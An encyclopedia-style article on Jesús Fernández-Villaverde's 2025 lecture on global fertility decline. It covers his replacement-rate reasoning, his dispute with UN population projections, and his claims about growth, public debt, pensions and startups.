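# Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's lecture "The Demographic Future of Humanity" and its economic claims

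## From the early talks to the London lecture, 2022 to June 2025

*The Demographic Future of Humanity* (2025) is a lecture by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, about falling birth rates and their economic effects. He gave the best-known version in London on 2 June 2025, from 42 pages of slides subtitled "Facts and Consequences". He argues that people worldwide already have too few children to replace themselves, and that the world's population will therefore peak around 2055, earlier than the United Nations' projection of the 2080s. He expects slower economic growth and strained public finances to follow. He had been presenting versions of this argument since 2021, and some of his numbers changed considerably over that time.

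### The speaker

Fernández-Villaverde is from Spain and specialises in monetary policy and business cycles, according to Deseret News (2024). He was also studying population by 2001, when he published a quantitative model of the historical move to smaller families. His main research on the subject is a long project with the economists Matthew Delventhal and Nezih Guner.

In *Demographic Transitions across Time and Space* (2022), the three collected birth and death rates for 186 countries, going back more than 250 years. A demographic transition is a country's passage from many births and many deaths to few of both. For each country, they fitted the crude birth rate (births per 1,000 people per year) with a flat line, then a straight decline, then another flat line, using an algorithm to find the start and end dates that fit best. They did the same for deaths. By this method, only Chad had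 not yet begun its fertility decline, and even there birth rates had been falling for 25 years. Later transitions were faster than earlier ones, and a country was more likely to start one if its neighbours already had. To explain this pattern, they built a model in which technology spreads outward from Britain and, as skilled work starts to pay better, parents have fewer children and educate them more.

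Delventhal and colleagues used crude birth rates because they require only counts of births and people, whereas a fertility rate also requires births by the mother's age, which many countries still measure badly. This matters because the lecture depends on getting the world's fertility rate right to within a few hundredths of a child.

Every year Fernández-Villaverde gathers official birth figures from Latin American governments for a class on the region's economic history. In 2019 he first noticed that the UN's numbers were too high, and the gaps later became "downright alarming", according to a passage from The Atlantic that the University of Pennsylvania quotes.

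### Fertility, replacement and momentum

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates for each age. Because it uses a single year's rates, it may not match the number of children women actually have. The replacement rate is the TFR at which each generation of women is replaced by one of the same size. It is usually given as 2.1.

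Fernández-Villaverde thinks 2.1 is right for rich countries and wrong for the planet. He uses a short formula:

replacement rate ≈ (1 + boys born per girl) / (share of women surviving to 30)

The reasoning is that a woman needs, on average, one daughter who lives long enough to have children herself. If 1.05 boys arrive for every girl, she must have 2.05 children to get one girl. If some girls die before 30, she must have slightly more. Survival to 30 is a stand-in for survival through the childbearing years, so the result is approximate. In London Fernández-Villaverde worked three cases:

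- United States: (1 + 1.05) / 0.98 ≈ 2.1
- Pakistan: (1 + 1.10) / 0.90 ≈ 2.33
- World: (1 + 1.08) / 0.95 ≈ 2.2

To replace themselves, 100 Pakistani women need to have about 233 children, because 111 of those children are girls and 100 of the girls reach age 30. Fernández-Villaverde attributes the higher replacement rate in poorer countries generally to selective abortion, which raises the number of boys per girl, and to higher mortality among young women.

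Fernández-Villaverde calculates the replacement rate from rounded inputs, and he has changed them. In January 2024, *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2024) used 1.07 boys per girl and 91% survival for the world and gave a replacement rate of 2.25, although the division comes to 2.27. For a generic developing country, it used 1.1 boys per girl and 80% survival, which gave 2.6. By the London lecture, the world figure had fallen to 2.19 before rounding. This change of less than a tenth of a child matters because, four months after those slides, he put world fertility between 2.1 and 2.2, close to the replacement rate.

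A population can keep growing after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still of childbearing age and have many babies in total even when each woman has few. This is called population momentum. Rising life expectancy also delays the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues roughly estimate a country's long-run population with a "rule of 85", which multiplies its annual births by 85. If 1,000 babies are born every year and everybody lives to 85, the population eventually settles at 85,000. South Korea's 230,000 births in 2023 correspond to a long-run population of 19.5 million, against 51.6 million now. Even this estimate is probably too high, since the rule holds births constant and the smaller generation of girls born today will presumably have fewer babies still.

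According to the same slides, births usually become too few to keep a population steady about 30 years after the TFR drops below replacement. With that lag, a drop below replacement in 2023 leads to a population peak in roughly the 2050s. Japan is a fair test of the lag. Its TFR fell below 2.1 in 1974, and its population shrank by an average of 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2019.

The UN publishes its population figures in World Population Prospects (WPP), which it revises every few years. The medium scenario is its central projection, and the low-fertility scenario assumes about half a child fewer per woman. In the 2022 edition, the medium scenario had population peaking at 10.43 billion in 2086. The newer medium scenario puts the peak in 2084, according to the Bush Center's *Our incredible shrinking planet*.

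### The argument before London

Fernández-Villaverde first set out the case in 2021, in three essays for the Spanish digital newspaper El Confidencial, all under the title "The Demographic Future of Humanity". In the first, which Ramishvili (2022) reposted in English as *Humanity's Demographic Future*, he expected world fertility to reach 2.1 around 2030 and population to peak between 2050 and 2060. He wrote that he could be wrong because religious families, who have more children, might become a larger share of the population, or because people might live longer. Governments might also find policies that work, as he thought the Czech Republic perhaps had.

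The second essay, which Public Discourse translated, already contained the growth arithmetic and the comparison of Japan with the United States that he would use in London. But it began with a benefit of population decline, which is that fewer people would put less pressure on natural resources. When someone in the Harvard audience raised this point in 2024, he was less encouraging. He replied that it will be hard to persuade voters to support climate policy when their pension and health systems are going bankrupt.

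When the third essay appeared in English, in Public Discourse (2022), he had new figures from China, where births had fallen from 12 million in 2020 to 10.6 million in 2021. He concluded that China's population had most likely peaked that summer. A podcast interview titled *Jesús Fernández-Villaverde on the Incoming Demographic Collapse* followed on 14 March 2022, though its notes described a discussion of opportunities as well as challenges.

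Estimates of when world fertility would fall below 2.1 children per woman then began to shift. In September 2022, Delventhal and colleagues extrapolated "naively" from the previous 25 years and put the date around 2040. Ten months later, in Macro Musings' *Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde on Demographic Trends, Recent Macroeconomic Developments, and AI's Implications*, Fernández-Villaverde said it might be 2023.

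New birth figures explain only part of this, because he had also raised the replacement threshold, from 2.1 in the 2021 essay and the 2022 paper to 2.2 or perhaps 2.25 in the Macro Musings interview. He put actual world fertility at about 2.2, which would still have been comfortably above the old threshold. The higher threshold is better reasoned, since 2.1 ignores the girls who die young in poor countries, but the change affects any comparison of his forecasts over time. He said in the interview that data arriving ten or twenty years later might put the crossing in 2022 or 2024. He now expected population to start falling around 2060 or 2065, later than he had said in 2021, even though he had then thought the crossing was still nine years off.

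The abstract for Fernández-Villaverde's Civitas Institute talk in Austin, *Economic Growth and the Demographic Future of Humanity*, is undated. It says 2023 "might be" the first year below replacement and puts the population peak in the late 2050s or 2060s, which suggests it was written in 2023 or early 2024. It gives the replacement rate as approximately 2.1, so not all of his publicity used the corrected figure by then.

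In January 2024 Fernández-Villaverde presented *The Wealth of Working Nations*, a paper about economic growth in the G7 countries and Spain, at a workshop of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. He ended the slides with "final thoughts" on humanity's demographic future, in which he wrote that the crossing had "most likely" already happened and put the peak back at around 2055, at 9.7 billion people. By May he was putting 2023 fertility at between 2.1 and 2.2, according to Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024). In August he wrote an article for the British weekly The Spectator, *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* (2024), and its headline stayed with the lecture from then on.

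He gave a version with a different emphasis at Harvard on 1 October 2024, as the Abigail Adams Institute's annual lecture, under the title *Family Matters* (2024). Deseret News reported his estimate of world fertility as 2.18, against the UN's 2.25 and a replacement rate of 2.2. He spent much of the lecture on remedies. He wanted laws that favour marriage, more affordable housing, and a year of fully paid parental leave, compulsory for both mothers and fathers. He also wanted schools and families to raise boys who would make better husbands. He said his aim was to let people have the children they already want.

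The Pennsylvania Gazette, his university's alumni magazine, then profiled him in *Are there enough babies?*, which the University of Pennsylvania dates to 23 October. In it he gave more weight to social influence, saying that if your four closest friends decide against children, you will probably do the same. The magazine linked this to the finding about neighbouring countries in his work with Delventhal and Guner. That link is a bit of a stretch, because in their model the spread between countries works through technology and schooling, and people don't copy each other's family size. On 1 November he recorded a podcast with the Hoover Institution (2024) and repeated two of his favourite lines, that "the demographic winter is coming" and that Japan's present is everyone else's future.

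### London and after

Fernández-Villaverde gave the London lecture to a professional audience at a symposium on the economics of demographic change. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) hosted the event at its headquarters. It was the seventh research symposium the bank had organised with the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists. The EBRD (2025) programme scheduled his lecture as the first of two keynotes, from 16:40 to 17:40 on the Monday, after papers on subjects such as housing costs and free contraception in Burkina Faso. Matthias Doepke of the London School of Economics gave the other keynote the next day, on women's work and fertility. Each of the eight research papers had a discussant, an economist assigned to respond to it. The keynotes had only someone to introduce the speaker, so the programme included no formal reply to the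 lecture.

The slides, dated 31 May, begin with the Spectator headline and the main claims. Fernández-Villaverde then explains the fertility measures and the replacement formula, goes through fertility rates country by country, and challenges the UN's estimates and projections. He then turns to the economic consequences.

He posted his own summary on X, and many people probably know the lecture through it. He wrote that fertility is falling in rich and poor countries, both secular and religious, faster than even he had expected ten years earlier. He put fertility at 1.06 in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey, all below the United States. He dated the acceleration to around 2014, well before the pandemic. He also said that the 2024 edition of WPP was full of data and forecasts that made little sense to him or to his coauthor Patrick Norrick of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI),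 a think tank in Washington. On 3 June the X account More Births posted a thread about the lecture.

Two weeks later, on 16 June, Roger Pielke Jr. (2025), a colleague at AEI, borrowed the headline for his own post, *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*. He reproduced several slides, including one in which Fernández-Villaverde points out that his 2055 peak is simply the UN's low-fertility scenario. The UN had therefore already published a path much like his, and the argument is over which path is likelier. Pielke then went beyond the lecture to discuss a 2024 paper by Spears and colleagues on what happens if low fertility lasts for centuries. He mistakenly wrote that a long-run TFR of 1.2 would reduce the world's population to a billion in 2240, but the passage he quotes from the paper gives the year as 2340.

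Religious media also covered the talk. Catholic World News' *Global fertility crisis is 'worse than you think,' Ivy League economist warns* consisted of a few lines of quotation and a reference to the slides, and it kept the word "likely" in Fernández-Villaverde's claim about 2023.

Spanish-language readers had known the argument for longer, though not always in an accurate form. In a column for the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio, eight months before the London lecture, Vásquez (2024) attributed to Fernández-Villaverde an estimate that South Korea will have only 12 million people in about three decades. This is impossible without a catastrophe, because most of the 52 million Koreans alive today will still be alive then. The mistake probably goes back to the first essay, where Fernández-Villaverde wrote loosely of a fall to 12 million "in a few decades". On Macro Musings he had put the loss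 at 80% over a century, which is at least arithmetically possible.

The Atlantic published its long article on 30 June 2025 and included Fernández-Villaverde's doubts about the UN's data. He returned to Macro Musings in early 2026, and the first topic in the episode notes was "his rise on X" (Macro Musings, 2026).

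## The lecture's population claims and the dispute with the United Nations

In London, Fernández-Villaverde argued that the UN overestimates both current and future births. His forecast of a population peak in 2055 depends on both claims. Correcting the figures for current births would probably bring the UN's projected peak forward by only a few years. Most of the 29-year gap between the two forecasts comes from assumptions about future births.

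### Fertility by country

His slides give 2024 total fertility rates of 1.60 in the United States, 1.55 in Mexico and 0.98 in Thailand, alongside the figures for Turkey, Iran and Colombia that he posted on X. In a 2026 interview with Thompson for *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, he put the United States at about 1.57, Colombia at 1.1 (much the same as before) and Thailand at 0.8. These are his own figures, given in conversation, and Thailand's would mean a fall of nearly a fifth in about two years.

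The ranking is less certain than the general pattern of low fertility. If 4% of Mexican births go unrecorded, Mexico's actual fertility rate is 1.61, which moves it above the United States. But Colombia would reach replacement only if about half of its births were missing from the records, which is implausible.

### Four complaints about the UN's numbers

The UN's birth counts for Colombia, Egypt and Turkey are higher than the numbers those countries registered. This doesn't prove the UN wrong, because some parents register a birth late or never. Demographers therefore estimate what share of births are registered and scale the count up. Colombia registered about 445,000 births in 2024. If one in ten births went unregistered, the true number would be about 494,000.

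The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) draws on registers from 169 countries, 1,910 censuses and 3,189 surveys. Censuses and surveys are often years old, so estimates that rely on them can miss a sudden drop in births. The UN acknowledges that late and incomplete data remain a problem in many countries. Where registration is improving, the register captures a growing share of births, so actual births are falling faster than registered ones, which also favours Fernández-Villaverde's case.

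He also objects that the UN's population totals exceed recent censuses. Brazil's census found 203 million people, while the UN has 212 million. For Paraguay the numbers are 6.1 million and 6.9 million. Censuses miss people, so the true totals may lie somewhere in between. But if the censuses are right, the fertility rate should be corrected upward. If the UN has 4.4% too many Brazilian women and the right number of births, each woman is having more children than the UN thinks, and a rate of 1.60 should be 1.67. For Paraguay the adjustment would be 13%. A smaller population lowers the forecast for future population because there are fewer potential mothers, but it isn't evidence that each of them has fewer children.

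The UN also projects that fertility will recover in countries where it is very low. Nater (2024) reports in *UN population scenarios* that South Korea's rate was 0.72 and that the UN expects it to reach 1.30 by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde thinks such rebounds do "not make a lot of sense", as Pielke quotes him. The UN's recent record on South Korea is poor. It projected 350,000 births there for 2023, but the actual number was 230,000, according to Financial Times figures that Thompson cites.

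Finally, he finds some of the country figures implausible, and those for Colombia and Iran show why someone might. The UN Population Division expects 48 countries to reach their peak population between 2025 and 2054, and lists Colombia and Iran among those projected to grow most in percentage terms by 2054. Momentum and immigration could account for some growth, but it is odd to see a country with about one child per woman on that list.

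Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that the UN is slow to change its numbers because it spent 60 years warning about a population bomb. That may be true, but it is a guess about motives and doesn't show whether a birth count is right. The UN has also changed its forecast considerably on its own. Ten years before the 2024 edition, it estimated about a 30% chance that population would stop growing this century. It now estimates an 80% chance.

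The UN has not published newer projections that settle the dispute. In October 2026, its Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as current. The next edition was due in July 2026 but was delayed until 2027, partly because of aid cuts, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) from the campaign group The Overpopulation Project. Newspapers still use the 2024 figures. For example, *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), in the Austrian daily Kurier, reported the UN forecast as 10.3 billion people in the 2080s.

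### Is the world already below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde's corrections lower the world's TFR from the UN's 2.25 to 2.17. He puts the replacement rate at 2.21, so he concludes that humanity is already below replacement. The gap of 0.04 children per woman is half the size of his total correction, so if half of that correction is wrong, the world is exactly at replacement.

The UN's figures imply about 134 million births in 2024. Fernández-Villaverde's correction removes about 4.8 million of them, and an error of about 2.4 million would reverse the conclusion.

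The threshold is just as shaky. His own formula gives 2.19, not 2.21, and it uses a ratio of 1.08 boys per girl. The UN Population Division puts the world ratio at 1.05, and gives 1.08 only for the countries whose populations have already peaked, a group that includes China. With the world figure, the formula becomes:

(1 + 1.05) / 0.95 ≈ 2.16

By that standard, his own estimate of 2.17 is slightly above replacement.

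If his claim is wrong, it may soon become true. World fertility fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, or about 0.03 a year. At that pace, an error of 0.04 changes the date when fertility crosses replacement by little more than a year. "Likely" is therefore a fair word for his claim, and the exact year matters little. Even the UN attributes almost none of the growth it expects by 2054 to fertility above replacement. It attributes 79% to momentum and 19% to longer lives.

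### Where the 2055 peak comes from

One of the UN's existing scenarios happens to be close to Fernández-Villaverde's correction. It removes all births to girls under 18, which make up about 3.5% of the world's births, while his correction removes 3.6%. The table compares that scenario with the UN's medium and low-fertility scenarios, mostly using figures from Nater.

| UN scenario | TFR in 2024 | TFR in 2100 | Population peak |
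|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2.25 | about 1.8 | 10.3 billion in 2084 |
| No births under age 18 | 2.18 | 1.81 | just under 10 billion in 2078 |
| Low fertility | 2.00 | 1.36 | around 2055 (8.9 billion in 2050) |

Starting from roughly his level of fertility moves the peak by six years, not 29. The match isn't perfect, because very young mothers live mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, while the countries he wants to correct are largely elsewhere. His own slides still suggest something similar, since correcting Brazil alone moves the peak from 2084 to 2080. Even that is a large shift for a country with under 3% of the world's people. It happens because population barely changes for years around the peak, so a small change in numbers can move the date of the maximum considerably.

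His 2055 date relies on the UN's low-fertility scenario. He told Thompson that his scenario and the UN's low one are "on top of each other", and that the disagreement is already down to "the second decimal". The second claim is true of current fertility, which he puts at 2.17 and the UN at 2.25, but the UN's medium and low scenarios differ by more than 0.4 children per woman by 2100. The low scenario also starts at 2.00, well below his own estimate, so fertility would have to fall quickly to reach the path he says his scenario follows.

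Adopting the low scenario also lowers the peak. In January 2024 he expected 9.7 billion people in 2055. The low scenario has only 8.9 billion in 2050, so he has kept the date of the peak but reduced its size by about 800 million people.

Nater calls the low scenario more of a thought experiment than a forecast, because it assumes that fertility drops overnight. She writes for Population Connection, an American group that wants a smaller world population, so she would presumably welcome that outcome.

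Still, the path is not absurd. If fertility kept falling by 0.03 a year, it would go from 2.17 to about 1.7 in 15 years. In the UN's medium scenario, it falls only to 2.1 by the late 2040s, about a fifth of the pace since 1990. Part of this slowdown occurs because women in high-fertility countries are becoming a larger share of the world's women, which holds up the average. The rest depends on fertility trends within countries, above all on whether low birth rates recover.

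### Do low birth rates recover?

The UN's statistical model assumes that they recover somewhat. Once a country has completed its fall to low fertility, the model pulls its rate towards a long-run level:

next period's TFR = long-run level + ρ × (current TFR − long-run level) + random variation

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a tenth of the remaining gap closes each period. The long-run level differs by country, but it depends partly on what happened in countries that have already recovered. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of this part of the model used 21 such countries, 19 of them in Europe.

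As evidence for a rebound in fertility, the 2024 edition of the UN's projections used 39 countries where fertility had fallen below two children per woman and then risen for at least two consecutive five-year periods. Pielke quotes the passage. This is an awkward way to choose the evidence, because a country is included only if its fertility recovered. The UN also argues that progress towards gender equality and better prospects for young families should help people have the children they want. It projects only a small rebound, with fertility across the countries whose populations have already peaked rising to 1.4 by 2100 (95% range 1.2 to 1.8). For China and South Korea, it puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1% or less.

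Long before the lecture, in 2012, the demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu argued that the UN had no good reason to expect fertility to recover in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, because its evidence came mostly from Europe. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014), a paper on the UN's method, reports their objection.

Ciganda and colleagues, most of whom work at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, have checked what happened to past recoveries in fertility. Their paper is the best test of Fernández-Villaverde's complaint, though they did not write it as a reply to him. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had fallen below 1.5 births per woman. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point. In 32 of those 40, it has since dropped below 1.5 again.

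They also trained a small neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories. It uses 12 years of a country's fertility data to predict the next 15, with no built-in assumption about recovery. To test it, they gave it only the data up to 1995, 2000 or 2006 and compared its forecasts with what followed in 144 populations. They re-estimated the UN's model under the same conditions. The two were about equally accurate overall. But for populations starting below 1.5 births per woman, the UN's model was too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years of the forecast. The network's errors for those populations averaged close to zero.

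The UN thinks the world's population will probably peak between the mid-2060s and 2100, which puts 2055 outside the likely range. In the test, however, the UN model's ranges were too high for countries with moderately low fertility, which affects how far to trust the UN's probabilities. Where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1, nearly 20% of actual values fell below the model's 80% range, when only 10% should have.

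Fernández-Villaverde therefore has a good case on rebounds, but the same paper gives much less support to his overall path. In countries at or above replacement, the UN's model erred in the opposite direction, with forecasts 0.09 births too low. Across 130 countries, weighted by population, the network's forecast of average fertility in 2038 is 1.76, compared with the UN's 1.81. The low-fertility scenario would put those countries at about 1.3. On this evidence, the UN's forecast is a little too high, but not nearly enough for population to peak in 2055. However, the network's forecast includes slight recoveries where fertility is lowest, and Ciganda and colleagues think these are more likely to prove too high than too low.

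### Postponed births

Some of today's low fertility may reflect women having children later. If women have the same number of children but mothers' average age rises by 0.1 years each year, ten years' worth of births takes about eleven years to arrive. The TFR is then about 10% too low until the average age stops rising. Correcting for that would raise Colombia's rate from 1.06 to about 1.2, which hardly changes its prospects. A much smaller delay matters for the world figure. If mothers' average age rises by just one week a year, the correction raises the world rate from 2.17 to 2.21.

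Fernández-Villaverde accepts that the number of children women have over their lifetimes is what matters in the long run. But he told Thompson that nobody can wait for that number, because it takes decades to measure.

Postponement did mislead people once. In the 1990s, fertility dropped below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, then rose in most of those countries, largely because women stopped delaying births as fast. But a country can't count on getting its postponed births back. Ciganda and colleagues found that most of these gains have since disappeared. In South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, people delayed marriage or gave it up, and fertility kept falling after 2006, although all three leading models in the test had predicted a rise.

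### Other forecasts

The Wittgenstein Centre, a group of demographers in and around Vienna, asks panels of experts to judge where fertility will settle. Its medium scenario has about 1.7 births per woman at the end of the century and a world population of 9.9 billion in 2100. The population peaks around 2080, according to *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) from IIASA, one of the centre's partner institutes.

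The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), in Seattle, projects lower fertility than the United Nations does. It expects a world rate of 1.59 births per woman in 2100, which is still well above the 1.36 in Fernández-Villaverde's preferred scenario. IHME links fertility to girls' schooling, contraception, child mortality and population density. Demographers criticised its earlier projections for their baseline data and for how they handled countries that already had low fertility.

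He has some support outside demography. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, says in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) that population could peak at 8.9 billion by 2053. The US Census Bureau, however, expects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026), which cites Axios.

### Beyond the peak

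Fernández-Villaverde also applies his rule of 85 to Colombia:

445,000 births × 85 years ≈ 37.8 million people

Colombia has more than 50 million people today. The calculation assumes constant births, lives of 85 years, no migration and a register that counted every birth. If the register missed one birth in ten, the result rises to 42 million. If the register is complete but people live to 78 instead of 85, the result falls to 34.7 million. As with South Korea, the result is probably too high, because at Colombia's current TFR each generation of women is about half as large as the one before.

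Pielke took this kind of arithmetic much further for the whole world, using Spears and colleagues' *Long-term population projections* (2024). If the world settled at 1.2 children per woman, each generation would be about 57% as large as the previous one, and population would halve roughly every 40 years. Annual births would fall from about 135 million in 2022 to about 10 million by 2280. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and only 26 billion more would ever be born, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

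The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a fertility rate of 1.2 and holds it there for centuries. Spears and colleagues also modelled futures in which fertility recovers, which Pielke left out. Over such long periods, the fertility assumption greatly affects the result. In the central scenario of IIASA's November 2026 projections, fertility settles at 1.75 and the population is 4.2 billion in 2300. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

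## The lecture's economic claims: growth, public finances, innovation and immigration

Fernández-Villaverde's economic argument starts from accounting. Total output is output per worker times the number of workers, so for small changes the growth rates simply add:

output growth ≈ labor productivity growth + labor growth

In London he applied this to the United States at two dates. Around 2000, productivity grew by 2% a year and labor by 1%, so the economy grew by 3%. He expects labor to shrink by 1% a year around 2050, so with the same productivity growth the economy would grow by only 1%.

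The identity is true by definition, but the numbers he puts into it can be wrong. It also doesn't show whether productivity would keep growing at 2% while labor shrinks. When there are fewer workers, each has more machines and buildings to use, which helps for a while, but he expects other, harmful effects to outweigh this benefit.

On the Hoover Institution podcast in 2024 he gave a bleaker version, in which productivity grows by only 1.2% and labor again shrinks by 1%. Growth then averages 0.2%, and output falls in about half of all years. The last figure is right if annual growth typically differs from its average by about two percentage points. With the same variation around the 2.8% average he gave for recent decades, output would fall in about one year in twelve.

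### Will American labor shrink by 1% a year?

The number of workers in the United States will probably not be falling by 2050. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projects in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) that population growth will slow to an average of 0.1% a year between 2037 and 2056 and then stop. It expects the number of people aged 25 to 54 to rise until 2042 and fall afterwards. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at Fernández-Villaverde's university, projects in its *Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook* (2026) that the number of workers will still be growing slightly at mid-century.

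| | Labor growth | Productivity growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, around 2000 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Lecture, around 2050 | −1% | 2% | 1% |
| Penn Wharton, 2047–2056 | 0.12% | about 1.2% | 1.3% |

He is more pessimistic than Penn Wharton about labor and more optimistic about productivity. These differences nearly cancel, so his total is close to that mainstream forecast. CBO forecasts slightly faster growth, at 1.5% in 2056, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways* (2026).

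Immigration accounts for much of the difference on labor. CBO expects the US population to start shrinking in 2030 without immigration. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* projects that, with zero net immigration, the number of people aged 20 to 64 would fall from 203.0 million in 2025 to 202.0 million in 2027, or about 0.25% a year. The San Francisco Fed (2025) puts the turning point much later, around 2042, but it counts only prime-age workers, which excludes most of the people now retiring.

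Penn Wharton assumes that migration adds 0.36% a year to the population. About three-quarters of migrants are of working age, so without migration, labor growth would be roughly half a percentage point lower, at about −0.4% a year. The loss of migrants' children would lower it somewhat further, but it would still be well above −1%.

A fall of 1% a year is a reasonable long-run figure for a country without immigration. At CBO's projected 1.53 children per woman, each generation is about 73% as large as the one before, a fall of about 1% a year over 30 years. But many of the people working in 2050 were born when American fertility was near 2. Even Japan's working-age population shrank by only about 0.6% a year between 1991 and 2019.

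Recent net migration has been much lower than these forecasts assume for later decades. CBO expects net immigration to average 1.2 million a year from 2037, but its estimate for 2025 was 410,000. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) estimated that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left than arrived in 2025. The December update, *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (Brookings, 2026), projects that net migration will be negative in 2026 too. If net migration stayed negative, his labor figure would look considerably more plausible.

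### Japan and the United States

His main evidence that demography distorts how people judge economies is Japan. From 1991 to 2019, Japan's GDP grew by 0.83% a year, against 2.58% in the United States. GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.39% a year in Japan and 1.65% in the United States. At these rates, over 28 years, Japan's total output rose by about a quarter while American output doubled, but output per working-age adult rose by 47% in Japan and 58% in the United States.

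The comparison comes from "The Wealth of Working Nations". At the Hoover seminar in January 2024, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used 1990 as the starting year, which narrows the gap in growth per adult to 1.44% against 1.56%. From 1998 Japan is slightly ahead, with total growth of 31.9% against 29.5%. He said he chose 1998 by working backwards to find the year from which the two countries had grown equally. Their performance is similar from either starting year, but whether Japan did better depends on the year chosen.

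The paper also fits a standard growth model to the G7 countries and Spain. In the model, households decide how much to save, technology improves at a steady rate, and the working-age share of the population follows the data. A fall in that share acts like a fall in productivity. The model tracks most of the countries well, though John Cochrane, an economist at Hoover, pointed out that each country had its own rate of technological progress. When Fernández-Villaverde gave every country the American rate, the model still fitted Japan and Germany, but Canada and France fell short of it and Italy did much worse.

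Other people in the room objected that Japan is still much poorer than the United States and will never catch up if it grows only as fast. Fernández-Villaverde agreed, and said that rich countries had not been converging since the 1980s. On the podcast he went further, saying there must be something "deeply wrong" with economies that can't close the gap by copying American technology. So his adjustment answers the charge that Japan stagnated, but it doesn't show that Japan is doing as well as it could.

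Cochrane also objected to treating one measure as the right one, because output per hour is better for judging how productive workers are and total GDP is better for judging how many aircraft carriers a country can afford. Fernández-Villaverde accepted this too. He avoids output per hour partly because he considers the European data on hours worthless, and partly because strict labor laws can push the least productive people out of work, which makes the remaining workers look more productive on average.

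His answer about older workers is less convincing. Their output counts in GDP, but they don't count as working-age adults. He noted that the share of over-65s in work rose only from 24.3% to 25.3% in Japan, but from 11.8% to 20.2% in the United States, and guessed that correcting for this would strengthen Japan's case.

Counting older workers would probably weaken the lecture's comparison of Japan with the United States, because the number of older Japanese more than doubled over the same period, from about 15 million to 36 million. At Fernández-Villaverde's employment rates, Japan went from about 4 older workers per 100 working-age adults to about 12, while the United States went from about 2 to 5. Older workers therefore added more to growth per working-age adult in Japan than in the United States. If they produce about as much as other workers, counting them would widen the gap between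 the two countries by about 0.15 percentage points a year, but Japan would still look far better than its GDP suggests.

### Why total output matters for debt and pensions

Fernández-Villaverde argues that a shrinking economy can be a problem even if output per adult keeps growing, because a government's debt doesn't shrink with its population. Fewer taxpayers have to service the same debt, so total output is what matters.

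The standard formula makes the point precisely. The primary surplus is tax revenue minus all government spending except interest. To keep debt constant as a share of GDP, a government needs approximately:

primary surplus ≈ (real interest rate − real growth rate) × debt ratio

Suppose a country has debt of 100% of GDP and pays a real interest rate of 3%. (These numbers are illustrative and not from his slides.) If the economy grows by 3% a year, the government can keep debt at 100% of GDP without a primary surplus, because the economy grows as fast as the debt. If growth drops to 1%, it needs a primary surplus of about 2% of GDP every year, through higher taxes or lower spending.

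But interest rates may also fall. A smaller workforce needs less new capital, and people who expect a long retirement tend to save more. If the real rate in the example fell from 3% to 2%, the required surplus would halve. If it fell by as much as growth did, the country would need no surplus. Japan has carried a very large public debt for decades, helped by very low interest rates.

In *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2025), CBO expects slower labor force growth to push US interest rates down and government borrowing to push them up, leaving the ten-year rate close to its average of the past 30 years. In its 2026 projections, the average rate on federal debt rises from 3.4% in 2025 to 4.2% in 2056.

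Low growth accounts for only part of the debt problem in CBO's projections. Debt reaches 175% of GDP by 2056. With inflation of about 2%, the real interest rate would be about 2.2%, against growth of 1.5%, so holding the debt steady as a share of GDP would take a primary surplus of about 1.2% of GDP. CBO instead projects a primary deficit of about 2.2%. The shortfall is therefore about 3.4% of GDP, of which nearly two-thirds is the primary deficit and the rest comes from interest rates exceeding growth.

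Ageing contributes to that deficit directly. According to the American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*, spending on Social Security and the main federal health programmes will grow from 11.2% of GDP to 14.1% by 2056. There are now 2.7 Americans aged 25 to 64 for each person over 65, and CBO expects 2.2 by 2056. If workers pay for pensions worth 40% of the average wage, that decline would raise the cost from about 15% of each worker's wage to 18%.

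Faster productivity growth helps less with funding pensions when they are tied to wages than when they are tied to prices, because wage-linked pensions rise as wages do. The number of workers per retiree therefore matters more for pensions than total output does, and a country with a growing GDP can still have trouble paying them.

### New firms and new ideas

Fernández-Villaverde expects weaker productivity growth because he expects fewer new firms and because research yields less per researcher than it used to.

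Slower workforce growth can reduce the number of new firms. Established firms tend to grow at fairly predictable rates, so many of the extra workers end up in new companies when the workforce expands quickly, while established firms can absorb almost everyone when it stops expanding. In "Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit", Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin attribute roughly two-thirds of the long decline in the American startup rate to slower growth in labor supply.

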